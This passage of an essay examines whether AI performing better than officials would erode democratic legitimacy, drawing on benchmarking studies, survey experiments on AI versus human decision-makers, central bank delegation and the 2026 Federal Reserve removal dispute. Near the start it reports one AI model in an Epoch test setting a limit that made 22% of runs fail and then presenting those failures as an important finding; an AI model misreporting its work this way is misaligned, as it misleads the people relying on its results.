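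The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers is a small sample. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, had similar problems.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements for human employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement. One model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding.

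In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. However, Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A basic chart is a clearly defined task, but they expect other tasks to follow, so a defence of human government should not depend on AI staying bad at open-ended work.

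A second obstacle, which better AI would not remove, is that the public has to believe the graders. Epoch's staff know what a good Epoch chart looks like, and the researchers knew what a good answer to their own question required. But experts on school reform or policing often disagree about what good work is, sometimes along party lines. An AI system could design an excellent reform and still have no way to show people who distrust the graders that it is excellent.

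### Which parts of governing have a score

AI can most easily be shown to outperform officials where they apply a settled rule to facts that someone can check later. Disability claims, tax assessments and many permits are like this, because auditors can re-examine a sample and count the mistakes. Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Even here, these measures can leave out valuable work, such as when a benefits officer notices that a claimant has misunderstood the form and phones her. An AI system that does better in a trial may also lose its advantage in use, as some governments have found with their own systems.

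Decisions on bail, parole and child protection are harder to score, because no one can observe what would have happened under a different decision. Researchers can estimate whether a machine would do better, but a sceptic can always question their assumptions. Designing a policy to meet an agreed goal, such as shorter hospital waiting times, is even harder to score. A government can run trials, but it cannot observe how the whole country would have fared under a different policy. Current AI systems also do not yet reliably meet professional standards in this work.

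There is no score for choosing goals or deciding how much each should count. A finance minister who moves money from hospitals to policing is setting something like *w* in the bail example. An auditor cannot mark that choice correct, though voters can reward or punish the minister for it.

A legislature can move this boundary by turning a disputed trade-off into a rule. If parliament declared that detaining one defendant is half as bad as one defendant reoffending, *w* would be 0.5, and System B would do less harm than the court by the law's measure. Judges could then be compared with AI as readily as benefits staff can, but parliament could not, because there is no correct value of *w* to check its choice against. Step 2 is therefore much stronger for appointed officials, whose posts depend on competence, than for the elected politicians who set their goals.

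## How people judge officials once AI is the comparison

After the audit, newspaper readers can learn that the benefits office got 12% of claims wrong and the AI system got 4% wrong. Step 3 holds only if they judge the office by comparing it with the AI system. Political scientists call this benchmarking. Most research on it covers comparisons with other countries, other towns or the past, because until recently there were few machines to compare officials with.

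### The comparisons people already make

Voters often punish their government when the economy shrinks, but much less often when many countries' economies shrink at once. Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, investigated whether this was because voters compare their country with others. They divided each country's growth and unemployment into an international part, shared with other countries, and a domestic part, specific to that country. In a simplified version, if growth is 3% abroad and 1% at home, the international part is 3 and the domestic part is −2.

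Across a wide variety of democracies, the domestic part of economic growth affected the vote for the government more than the international part did. Growth relative to other countries had up to twice the effect of total national growth.

Few voters know how fast other economies are growing. Kayser and Peress found evidence that journalists make the comparison for them by reporting national figures in light of foreign ones. Something similar could happen with AI. Hardly anyone would read an audit of disability claims, but many people would see a headline about an AI system that makes a third as many mistakes as the staff.

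People seem to make comparisons outside economics too. Asmus Leth Olsen (2017) found that they judge public services against past results and the results of similar services. Catherine De Vries (2018) argued that Europeans judge the European Union against how they think their own country would do outside it. In China, Haifeng Huang (2015) found that people who overestimated living conditions abroad thought less of their own country and government. When he gave people accurate information about foreign conditions, their opinion of China improved.

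### What a better benchmark does to satisfaction

A simple model shows how this could work:

S = p + k(p − r)

S is people's satisfaction with the government, p is its performance as they see it, r is the benchmark's performance, and k is the weight they give to the comparison. Suppose performance runs from 0 to 100, the government scores 60, and k is 0.5. If people compare it with a neighbouring country that scores 55, their satisfaction is 60 + 0.5 × 5, or 62.5. If they start comparing it with an AI system that scores 85, their satisfaction falls by 15 points to 60 − 0.5 × 25, or 47.5, even though the government has done nothing differently.

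The government could win back the lost satisfaction by improving, but the AI system may be improving as well. The formula is equivalent to S = (1 + k)p − kr, so with k at 0.5, each extra point of performance adds 1.5 points of satisfaction, and each point added to the benchmark takes away half a point. The government would have to raise its score from 60 to 70 to bring satisfaction back to 62.5. After that, it would have to improve by one point for every three points the AI system improved to keep satisfaction steady.

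In the model, if the AI system failed publicly and people came to rate it 40, satisfaction with the same government would rise to 70. If k were zero, satisfaction would stay at 60 however good the AI system was, and step 3 would be false.

It is hard to show that k is above zero, partly because a country's relative performance contains its own performance. In *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville challenged the claim that voters judge their economy by comparing it with other countries' economies. A voter might care only about growth at home. That growth equals growth abroad plus the difference between the two, so researchers who split it into those two parts will find that the difference affects her vote, even though she never compares countries.

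A voter who doesn't compare her country with others would respond equally to growth abroad and to the difference between growth at home and abroad, while a voter who does would respond more to the difference. Kayser and Peress reported this stronger response to the difference, so their case depends on how reliable that finding is. Even if it is reliable, voters may instead be excusing governments for worldwide recessions they did not cause. They would then be using other countries to work out who is to blame, not to decide how satisfied to be. Experiments can help because researchers can change only the comparison.

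### Asking about AI first

Florian Stoeckel, Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovács ran the most direct experiment on AI as a benchmark. They surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. The polling company YouGov drew the samples from its online panels and designed them to approximate each country's population. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

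Respondents imagined applying for a public-sector job. They said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination if an AI system ran the selection, and how likely if human recruiters did. A random half answered about AI first, and the other half about humans first. Each group gave its first answer before the survey mentioned the alternative, so the researchers could compare it with the other group's answer about the same type of recruiter, given after the alternative had come up.

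People were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had just thought about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about human recruiters. Stoeckel interprets this in a second announcement, the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. He thinks people pay more attention to the failings of human decisions once AI is a visible alternative, and that AI may come to seem more consistent or impartial as well as faster and cheaper.

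Neither announcement gives the size of the effects. With 11,000 respondents, even a shift too small to matter politically can be statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that thinking about AI changes opinions of human recruiters than that the change is large.

The results rule out the explanation that answering any question about discrimination makes people more worried about discrimination in general. If it did, whichever recruiter came second would have caused more concern, but AI caused less when it came second.

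Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that people often adjust an answer towards one they have just given. This could produce the same results even if nobody thought AI was better. The table shows two invented sets of average answers, on a scale where 100 is the greatest concern.

| | AI, asked first | AI, asked second | Humans, asked first | Humans, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
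| People contrast AI with humans | 40 | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| People stay close to their first answer | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

Concern about human recruiters is five points higher when people are asked about them second, while concern about AI is five points lower when it comes second. People may be contrasting the two, in which case AI worries them less than human recruiters do and makes the humans look worse. Or they may be staying close to their first answer, in which case AI worries them more and some of that worry carries over to the humans.

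Only the contrast would support step 3. If opinions of AI carried over to officials, a machine that people admired would improve the officials' reputation. The averages for the recruiter each group rated first would help show which of the two happened, but the announcements do not include them.

### Whether people expect AI to be fairer

Stoeckel's interpretation is more plausible if people already tend to think of machines as impartial, and other experiments suggest that they do in some circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), participants imagined applying for jobs at two companies and said which hiring procedure they would prefer. An experienced human resources manager would use personal judgement to decide at one company, while an AI program would decide from large amounts of data at the other. Across the paper's experiments, people's preference for human decision-makers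 reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias.

People may also consider an unfavourable decision fairer if AI made it than if a human did. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found this in six experiments with 2,794 participants. The participants reacted less negatively as a result, apparently because they thought of AI as unemotional. In the benefits office, this would matter most to claimants who had been turned down, whose consent is hardest for a government to win.

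This reputation for fairness is fragile, though. When Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased too, the difference in perceived fairness shrank. So how fair people think AI is may depend on what they last heard about it. After a scandal about a biased hiring program, asking people about AI first might affect their opinions of human recruiters quite differently.

Stoeckel sees a danger in this, because opinions of AI can improve even if the system is still biased. Someone who wants the public to accept a system could talk about the failings of human officials instead of showing that the system works fairly. A vendor could sell a hiring tool to a ministry this way without publishing any test results.

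### Fear of discrimination and the right to decide

Stoeckel and his colleagues measured how likely people thought they were to suffer discrimination. Someone could become more worried about this and still believe that the public body has the right to choose its own staff. Bias is a failure of throughput in Schmidt's scheme, so the worry could eventually damage legitimacy, but the experiment does not show that. Asking people whether they would accept a rejection, or whether recruiters should have the power to reject them, would have measured legitimacy more directly.

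The respondents weren't told that AI did better, either, so they had only their existing ideas about AI to go on. This makes the result more striking, since merely mentioning AI was enough to change opinions of human recruiters. But it also means the experiment cannot show what an audit like the one in the benefits office would do. Real figures might have a larger effect than a vague idea of AI, or a smaller one if people had expected AI to do even better.

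People do use performance figures when researchers provide them. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) asked about 9,000 respondents to choose from pairs of decision-makers, either for releasing defendants before trial or for approving bank loans. Respondents were told whether each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the rate of crime or loan default that resulted from its decisions, and how often it wrongly judged white people and members of minorities to be bad risks. The crime or default rate mattered most to their choices, and the gap between the error rates for the two groups mattered least.

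That ranking makes it harder to generalise from fear of discrimination. People may worry about bias when a survey asks about it, then give it little weight when they can see the other results. However, Bansak and Paulson asked people to pick a decision-maker, whereas step 3 is about how people rate the officials they already have. A respondent could pick the better algorithm and still think the human was doing a decent job.

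Researchers also don't know how long the effect of thinking about AI lasts. In Stoeckel's experiment, people answered the second question soon after the first, and they may have forgotten the comparison by the next day. Headlines about AI could keep reminding them of it, but people could also get used to machines being better at some things, as they have with arithmetic.

An earlier University of Exeter announcement, *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, describes what appears to be the same survey and says that YouGov collected the data in spring 2025. A repeat today could find a smaller difference between the two groups even if comparisons with AI had become more common, because putting the AI question first changes little if people already have AI in mind when they think about recruiters.

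People also differ in how they see AI. In the same survey, about a third of respondents saw generative AI as an opportunity for their own job security, a third as a threat, and a third as both. In the United Kingdom, 48% of people who did not use it saw it as a threat, compared with 21% of those who did. These answers are about jobs, not about how well AI would govern. But if people who use AI also think more highly of its abilities, r will vary from person to person and could rise as use grows.

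*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, which draws on data from 37,097 people in 38 European countries, found that those who expect AI to replace jobs are less satisfied with democracy than those who expect it to create them. A fall in satisfaction as AI spreads would therefore not prove that people were comparing AI with officials.

### AI as a benchmark for a whole government

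Recruitment is one task, and no AI system has a record of doing everything a government does. Another country is a convenient benchmark for all of it, because it also has to collect taxes, run hospitals and police its streets, and pay for them out of one budget.

People can make the comparison even without a record. On De Vries's account, Europeans were judging the European Union against life outside it, and no member country had tried leaving before Britain did, so people had to imagine the alternative. They can imagine government by AI too, but then r depends on their imagination, and Huang's research shows how misleading that can be. Suppose people think an AI system deserves a score of 95 when it deserves 85. In the model, satisfaction with a government that scores 60 falls to 42.5 instead of 47.5. Publishing honest test results would then raise satisfaction with human officials by five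 points, even if the tests showed that the machine was better.

People also seem to prefer nearby benchmarks. *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026) reports a survey in Mexico that offered people information about how their municipality performed relative to others. Respondents preferred comparisons with nearby municipalities. This is sensible if they want to know how well their officials are doing, because nearby places probably have similar problems, so when one does better, its officials are a likely reason.

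Comparing officials with an AI system reveals much less about how hard or how well they are working than comparing them with other officials. If the benefits office in the next region applied the same law to similar claimants and got only 4% of claims wrong, the public could reasonably ask why its own staff got 12% wrong. The cause might be poor management or too little training. But if only a machine can get as few as 4% wrong, the staff may be doing as well as people can, and it would be unfair to blame them. Some people will conclude that the comparison with AI is irrelevant, which in the model means that k is close to zero.

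People may therefore be slower to compare officials with AI than with other officials. But if they do compare officials with AI, the comparison may be more damaging, because a new manager would not make the officials perform as well as the AI.

The damage also depends on how much of the government's work people can compare with AI's. Suppose AI is the benchmark for a fifth of it, mostly benefits and tax assessments, and a neighbouring country is still the benchmark for the rest. With the earlier scores, the overall benchmark is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 55, or 61. Satisfaction then falls only 3 points, from 62.5 to 59.5, compared with 15 points if AI were the benchmark for everything. The one-fifth share is invented, but only some parts of government have a clear score, and people may care more about the others. But voters don't calculate weighted averages, and a few embarrassing comparisons could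 shape their opinion of the whole government, especially if journalists kept repeating them.

People can also choose their comparisons. In experiments in France, Germany and the United Kingdom during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could choose what information to see about other countries tended to pick what fitted their existing view of their own government. Supporters of a government could likewise compare it with a worse-run neighbour and ignore AI, while its opponents cited every test on which AI did better. Better AI would then give critics another argument without changing many minds.

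The most believable comparison may be with another government that uses AI, rather than with AI alone. If a neighbouring country's benefits office adopted AI and its error rate fell to 4%, voters would see a similar country with a similar law getting better results, which is the kind of benchmark they already use. They could fairly blame their own ministers for failing to do the same. But the better-performing government would also be a human one, and voters could respond by electing a party that promised to copy it.

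## What delegation to central banks and other agencies shows

On 6 May 1997, five days after his party won a landslide election, the British chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates instead of the government. Elected politicians were publicly conceding that an appointed committee would make these decisions better than they did. An unfavourable comparison with AI would force a similar concession, so if step 4 is right, episodes like this one should have made people doubt politicians' right to decide.

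### Why governments delegate

Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet's *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (2002) examines bodies, such as central banks, competition authorities and constitutional courts, that hold public authority but are neither elected by voters nor managed by elected politicians. A government may create such a body because it lacks expertise, needs detailed rules faster than a legislature could write them, wants someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions, or has trouble convincing people that it will keep a promise.

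Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, thought that a government that wants expertise should appoint people who share its aims and then supervise them. If it wants people to believe its promises, he thought, it should instead appoint someone who does not share its temptation to break them and whom it cannot easily overrule. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he compared this second arrangement to a trust, in which a trustee manages property without taking daily instructions from the person who handed it over.

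The audit found that the benefits office was inaccurate, which is a problem of expertise. The standard argument for independent central banks is about whether ministers will keep their promises, so it would hold even if they understood the economy perfectly.

### A promise that a government cannot make alone

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published the best-known version of this argument in 1983, building on work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In a simple form of their model, the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

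L = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices, and λ is how much the government values surprise inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows with the square of the rate, so 4% inflation does four times as much harm as 2%. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, wages already agreed become cheaper for employers, who hire more workers for a while.

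The government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation adds harm at the rate π and benefit at the rate λ, so the government raises it until the two are equal, at π = λ. If λ is 4, people can work out that the government will choose 4% inflation, so they expect 4%. The 4% inflation then surprises nobody, and the government's loss is ½ × 4², or 8. If inflation were zero and people expected zero, the loss would be 0.

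Promising zero inflation does not solve the problem. If people believed the promise, the government could break it by choosing 4% inflation, for a loss of 8 − 16 = −8, which is lower than the loss of 0 from keeping it. People know this, so they do not believe the promise.

Suppose the government instead hands the decision to a central banker who places no value on surprises. She chooses zero inflation, people expect it, and the loss falls from 8 to 0. A banker whose λ was 1 would choose 1% inflation, for a loss of ½. Kenneth Rogoff (1985) pointed out that a banker who cares much less about employment than the public does will do too little to protect jobs when a shock, such as a jump in oil prices, hits the economy.

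The central banker in this model has no more information or skill than the minister. She gets better results because she is not tempted and the minister cannot overrule her. Suppose people think there is a one-in-four chance that he will overrule her and set inflation at 4%, so they expect 1% on average. If he does not overrule her, inflation is zero, which is lower than people expected, and the loss is 4 because firms hire fewer workers. If he does, the loss is −4. The average loss is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4, or 2. The threat of being overruled therefore does harm even in years when the minister does not carry it out.

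Some evidence suggests that central bank independence works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, with no measurable difference in growth or unemployment. But this is a correlation, and Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation can produce both low inflation and an independent central bank.

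A government that delegates monetary policy to guard against its own temptation to inflate isn't admitting that it is incompetent. Voters may well respect a government that limits its own power, so central banks are an easier test of legitimacy than AI would be. But few voters have heard of the Barro–Gordon model of that temptation. Many probably assume that central bankers set interest rates because they know more about the economy than ministers do, and for those voters central banks are a closer precedent for AI.

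### Why a better agent is harder to control

Principal–agent theory covers delegation in general, and researchers have begun to apply it to governments' use of AI. A principal, such as a parliament, gives a task to an agent, such as a regulator, that knows more about the task and may have different aims. When something goes wrong, the parliament cannot easily tell whether the regulator was unlucky, careless or pursuing its own aims. The parliament can demand reports, let people take complaints to court, tie the regulator's budget to results or dismiss its leaders, but these methods work badly if only the regulator understands the work.

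In *Competence versus Control*, Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl (2020) argued that governments face a dilemma when they delegate. They come to depend on a very competent agent, which can use that dependence to resist them, but controlling an agent tightly prevents it from developing or using its abilities. Dictators have this problem with their armies, since a strong army can stage a coup and a weak one can lose a war. In *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, Rittberger (2024) applied the idea to the European Union, whose member governments rely on the Commission and many other bodies to regulate their common market.

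The benefits office example shows how dependence can grow. Suppose the office has handed all of its 10,000 monthly claims to the AI system, which gets 4% of them wrong. If the staff took the work back and got 12% wrong, there would be 800 more wrong decisions a month. If the AI system had improved and got only 1% wrong, taking the work back would mean 1,100 more. If the staff were also out of practice and got 20% wrong, it would mean 1,900 more. The minister might have the legal power to switch the system off at any time, but she would have less and less reason to use it. This would happen even if the AI system had no aims of its own.

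Supervision would also become harder. The auditors can count the AI system's errors because they can recognize a correct decision. If the system became better than they are at interpreting medical evidence, they could no longer assume it was wrong when its decision differed from theirs.

People might still believe in the minister's right to decide. But voters influence benefits decisions through the minister, and if she can't realistically change how the office works, they lose some of that influence. This would weaken the office's input legitimacy even while its results improved.

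### Who wants experts to decide

Many people are willing to let someone other than elected politicians decide. In a 1998 survey of Americans, reported in John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's *Stealth Democracy* (2002), about 31% agreed that the government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts, and 32% said the same about successful business people. About 48% agreed with at least one of these statements.

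Hibbing and Theiss-Morse did not think these people were hostile to democracy. They thought most Americans disliked political conflict and did not want to spend time on politics, but wanted to be sure the people in charge were not serving themselves. Experts would appeal to such people because experts seem to gain nothing from their decisions. A machine without a career or a party might appeal to them for the same reason.

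Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) took a different view of what people want. They found that people who were put off by ordinary party politics were often especially willing to join a discussion with their member of Congress. People may therefore favour experts mainly because they think the politics on offer is corrupt, in which case better politics would satisfy them as well as better experts would.

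European surveys have found even more support for experts. On an LSE blog in 2016, the political scientists Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella reported that 83% of people in Poland and 84% in Romania had a favourable view of decision-making by unelected experts. In Cyprus the figure rose from under 30% in 2008 to about 54% in 2015, a period in which the country's banking system collapsed. The rise seems to reflect disappointment with the government more than a change in beliefs about who should rule.

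Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, used a stricter definition and got a much lower number. They asked people in nine European countries whether expertise should guide politics, whether an elite should govern, and whether they disliked party politics. Only about 12% had the combination of views that counted as technocratic, though between 13% and 20% did in southern and eastern Europe. These respondents were dissatisfied with representative government, but they were more educated and trusted politics more than people with populist views. Populists also wanted more expertise in politics but rejected rule by an elite.

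A preference for expertise is therefore much more common than a preference for technocracy. Bertsou also ran an experiment on which stages of policymaking people wanted experts to handle. In 2017, 7,357 people in seven European countries chose between two ways of making policy on an issue such as climate change, immigration or taxes and pensions. The options varied in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out. The table shows how much more likely people were to choose a process when independent experts, rather than elected politicians, handled a given stage.

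| Stage | All issues | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | +9 points | +18 points |
| Making the final decision | No significant difference | +7.5 points |
| Carrying it out | +9 points | +18 points |

Bertsou expected people to want elected politicians to make the final decision, but on most issues they did not seem to mind if someone else did. They were about five percentage points more likely to choose a process if a referendum replaced the vote in parliament. This counts against the view that voters are strongly attached to parliaments, although it also suggests that they still want some kind of public control.

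Poles preferred parliament to experts for the final decision by eight points, even though 83% of them had approved of expert decision-making in the earlier survey. Bertsou concluded that the survey question greatly overstates support for technocracy. People may have advice or administration in mind when they say experts should decide, or they may just be complaining about politicians.

The experiment deliberately left out results, so it cannot show whether people would have given experts the final decision if they had known that experts would decide better, which is the situation an AI audit would create. It does suggest that a government could use outside expertise to design and carry out policies without losing support, and might gain some. The gains came from people with low or medium trust in politics, whom a government has most trouble persuading.

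### Whether successful agencies weakened parliaments

In *Ruling the Void* (2013), Peter Mair argued that delegation was part of a wider decline of European party politics. As parties handed more decisions to agencies, courts and the European Union, elections decided less and voters had less reason to take part. Parties that had lost their loyal voters then found it harder to justify making decisions themselves, so they delegated more.

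West Germany is a difficult case for this argument. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, was independent from 1957 and became one of the country's most respected institutions. Yet turnout in the 1972 federal election was 91%. West Germans still took their parliament seriously while admiring an independent agency, at least while the parties had plenty to disagree about.

Distrust may also come before delegation. Bertsou and Pastorella found that people who distrusted representative institutions were more likely to favour rule by experts, but that living in a country that had already had a technocratic government made no difference. Those countries would be a good place to see expert government making people lose faith in politicians, but the researchers did not find that effect there.

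Delegation can even help an elected government. The British government chose the Bank of England's inflation target and could take credit when the Bank met it. The opposition Conservatives at first resisted the Bank's independence but accepted it in 2000. Ministers could no longer cut interest rates to win an election, so voters had one less reason to distrust them. This is a plausible account rather than a measured effect, because no one can observe how British politics would have developed if ministers had kept control of interest rates.

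The inflation of 2021–23 tested whether central banks could keep public support when their results were bad. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 11.1% in the United Kingdom that October. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2023. In the Bank of England's own survey, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with the Bank in 2022, for the first time since the survey began in 1999. By August 2023 the gap was 21 percentage points.

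These large falls in specific support did not lead governments to take back control of interest rates. Liz Truss promised to review the Bank of England's mandate while campaigning to become prime minister in 2022, but that November the government confirmed the existing 2% target. Public satisfaction with a body can therefore fall sharply while it keeps its legal authority, much as critics of step 4 would expect.

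But politicians, not the public, decided to let the central banks keep their power, and neither survey measured whether the public agreed. Inflation also came down fairly soon. If it had stayed at 10% for a decade, Easton's argument about persistent failure might have applied to central banks as well as to governments.

### When delegation is legitimate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worried that central banks had become too powerful after the financial crisis of 2008. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he proposed conditions that a democracy should meet before it protects an agency from day-to-day politics. The legislature should be able to state the goal clearly enough for outsiders to check whether the agency is meeting it. The public's preferences about that goal should be fairly settled, and politicians should have real trouble sticking to it. The agency should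 not have to make major choices about values or who gains and loses. Tucker also wanted agencies to explain their decisions in public, and legislatures to say in advance what would happen in an emergency.

Tucker argued that expertise alone does not justify independence, since ministers can take expert advice and then make the decision themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI system's lower error rate is a good reason for officials in the benefits office to consult it, and perhaps to let it handle routine claims. But the lower error rate does not justify stopping ministers from overruling the system unless they are also likely to interfere with claims for political gain, for example by approving more of them before an election.

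The Bank of England's interest rate decisions meet Tucker's conditions reasonably well but not perfectly, because higher rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages even when the Bank is only trying to control inflation. Bail decisions would fit much less well, because an AI system with the final say would have to weigh liberty against crime, which is the kind of choice Tucker wanted elected politicians to make.

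### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

Americans are now arguing about how much to protect agencies' independence. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that she could stay while she challenged her removal.

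The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the restriction on removing governors and said that a president must first give a governor notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause. Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (2026) reports that a separate 6–3 ruling the same day made it easier for Trump to dismiss members of other independent agencies.

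The majority relied on history to explain why the Federal Reserve was different, comparing it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had operated at a distance from politicians in the country's early decades. The Federal Trade Commission has expert staff too, but its commissioners lost their protection in the other ruling. So being good at its job does not entitle an agency to independence from the president under American constitutional law.

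On 7 August 2026, the White House told Cook that Trump was again considering dismissing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, had concluded that the case against her would be hard to win without important new facts, and that it was unsettled how far the ruling protects the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy.

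Trump had also been pressing for lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, his choice to chair the Federal Reserve, took office in May 2026. ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026) reported that Warsh promised on 1 July to keep the central bank independent and bring inflation down, which would probably rule out the cuts Trump wanted. Fortune (2026) commented that Warsh's credibility depends on people seeing him as independent. This concern is consistent with the Barro–Gordon model, since people who expect the president to get his way will expect higher inflation, whatever Warsh intends.

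The episode fits poorly with the idea that authority passes steadily from elected politicians to whoever performs better. An elected politician tried to take some authority back, and a statute stopped him, at least for now. Congress, which is also elected, passed that statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could remove the protection if it wanted presidents to have more control. Both sides can therefore claim to be defending the voters' choice, and the Federal Reserve's record on inflation does not show which is right.

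### What carries over to AI

A parliament could give an AI system a legal mandate, as it does a central bank. The mandate could specify which claims the system may decide, what counts as an error and who publishes the results. Elected politicians could then say that they gave the system its authority and still make the rules. This is probably the most useful part of the precedent, because the studies of obligation and fairness suggest that people's acceptance does not rest on results alone.

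Some tasks that governments might give to AI have goals as narrow as a central bank's. "Apply this statute correctly" is at least as precise as "keep inflation at 2%", but "improve the school system" is not. The public can also watch a central bank more easily than it could watch an AI system in a benefits office. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and thousands of journalists and investors study each decision. The AI system would make thousands of decisions a month, most of which only the claimant would notice. Publishing its overall error rate would help, but would not show whether it had treated a particular claimant badly.

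The largest difference between central banks and AI systems is that central banks have named office-holders. The governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter to the chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, and members of parliament can question the governor in person. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has a reputation to defend and a legal right to answer the charges against her. An AI system cannot be shamed or punished into doing better, so a human official would have to answer for its decisions. That official would need enough time and knowledge to overrule the system, or they would be blamed for decisions they did not control.

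An AI system's lack of ambition would not be enough to make a government's promises believable. If a minister can order engineers to change the system's instructions, people will expect her to do so whenever it suits her, as they would expect her to overrule a central banker she could dismiss at will. A credible system would need legal limits on who can change it, and those limits would make it harder to correct.

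The power to take the decision back is the hardest part to copy. If Congress or the British parliament abolished central bank independence, finance ministries would still have economists who could advise on interest rates, but a benefits office that had dismissed its assessors would have nobody to take over. The office could instead keep some assessors in practice by having them decide a tenth of the 10,000 monthly claims. At the audit's error rates, this would cause 80 more wrong decisions a month, and the claimants affected could fairly ask why the errors had to fall on them.

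## Experiments on AI and humans as public decision-makers

People run central banks, so the history of delegation cannot show whether the public would give a machine the same kind of power. Since 2019, researchers have tested this more directly. Most describe a public decision to survey respondents, randomly vary whether humans or AI make it, and compare the answers.

Much depends on whether the AI system assists officials or replaces them. In the benefits office, an assisting system would send its assessment of each claim to an officer, who could overrule it, while a system that replaced officers would send its decision straight to the claimant. Even if both got 4% of claims wrong, the assisting system would leave a human with the power to decide, at least on paper.

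### Political decisions

In an experiment from April 2019, 572 people from a German panel of unpaid volunteers read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. All saw the same pie chart of the spending. In one version of the text, politicians in the EU's institutions decided the budget; in another, AI decided it alone; and in the third, AI suggested a budget and the politicians passed it. In both AI versions, participants read that the system would use all available data to get the best results, but they were given no evidence that it did better than politicians.

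The table shows how average ratings differed from those for politicians alone, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can influence the decision (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process is fair and appropriate (throughput) | No significant difference | −0.35 |
| The process will achieve the budget's goals (output) | No significant difference | −0.22 |
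| Respondents accept and agree with the decision (output) | No significant difference | −0.35 |

AI alone scored lowest on every measure, although the researchers had expected people to think it would get better results. The pie chart showed the same spending each time, so people were less willing to accept the same budget when AI alone had decided on it. They may have doubted the AI's competence, or they may have thought it had no right to decide the budget. The questions did not separate these two reasons.

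The researchers concluded that people perceived budgeting by AI alone as illegitimate. "Less legitimate" would be more accurate, because AI alone averaged 3.15 for achieving the budget's goals, slightly above the midpoint. Politicians averaged only 1.90 for letting citizens influence the decision, so people thought they had very little influence to lose to AI.

More surprisingly, respondents thought the shared arrangement was about as fair as having politicians do everything, even though they knew that a machine was doing much of the work. They rated how automated it was at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for AI alone and 2.11 for politicians alone. The politicians' approval seems to have made up for every drawback of using AI except the loss of influence.

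But the text left out how often the politicians would change the AI's suggestions. If respondents had learned that politicians approved 99 of 100 suggestions without reading them, they might have rated the arrangement closer to how they rated AI alone. Claimants might likewise think less of a benefits office if they learned that its staff approved whatever the system recommended.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used questions similar to those in the budget experiment, which two of the same researchers had run, but applied them to a more concrete decision, where to put wind turbines. The survey took place in July and August 2022 and included 1,205 Germans, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. In one version, an AI system proposed sites based on technical and geographical data and on how residents felt about turbines. In the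 other, a citizens' council proposed them. Officials at a regional authority had to approve the sites in both versions. The text described the data the AI would use but gave no evidence that it had chosen better sites in the past.

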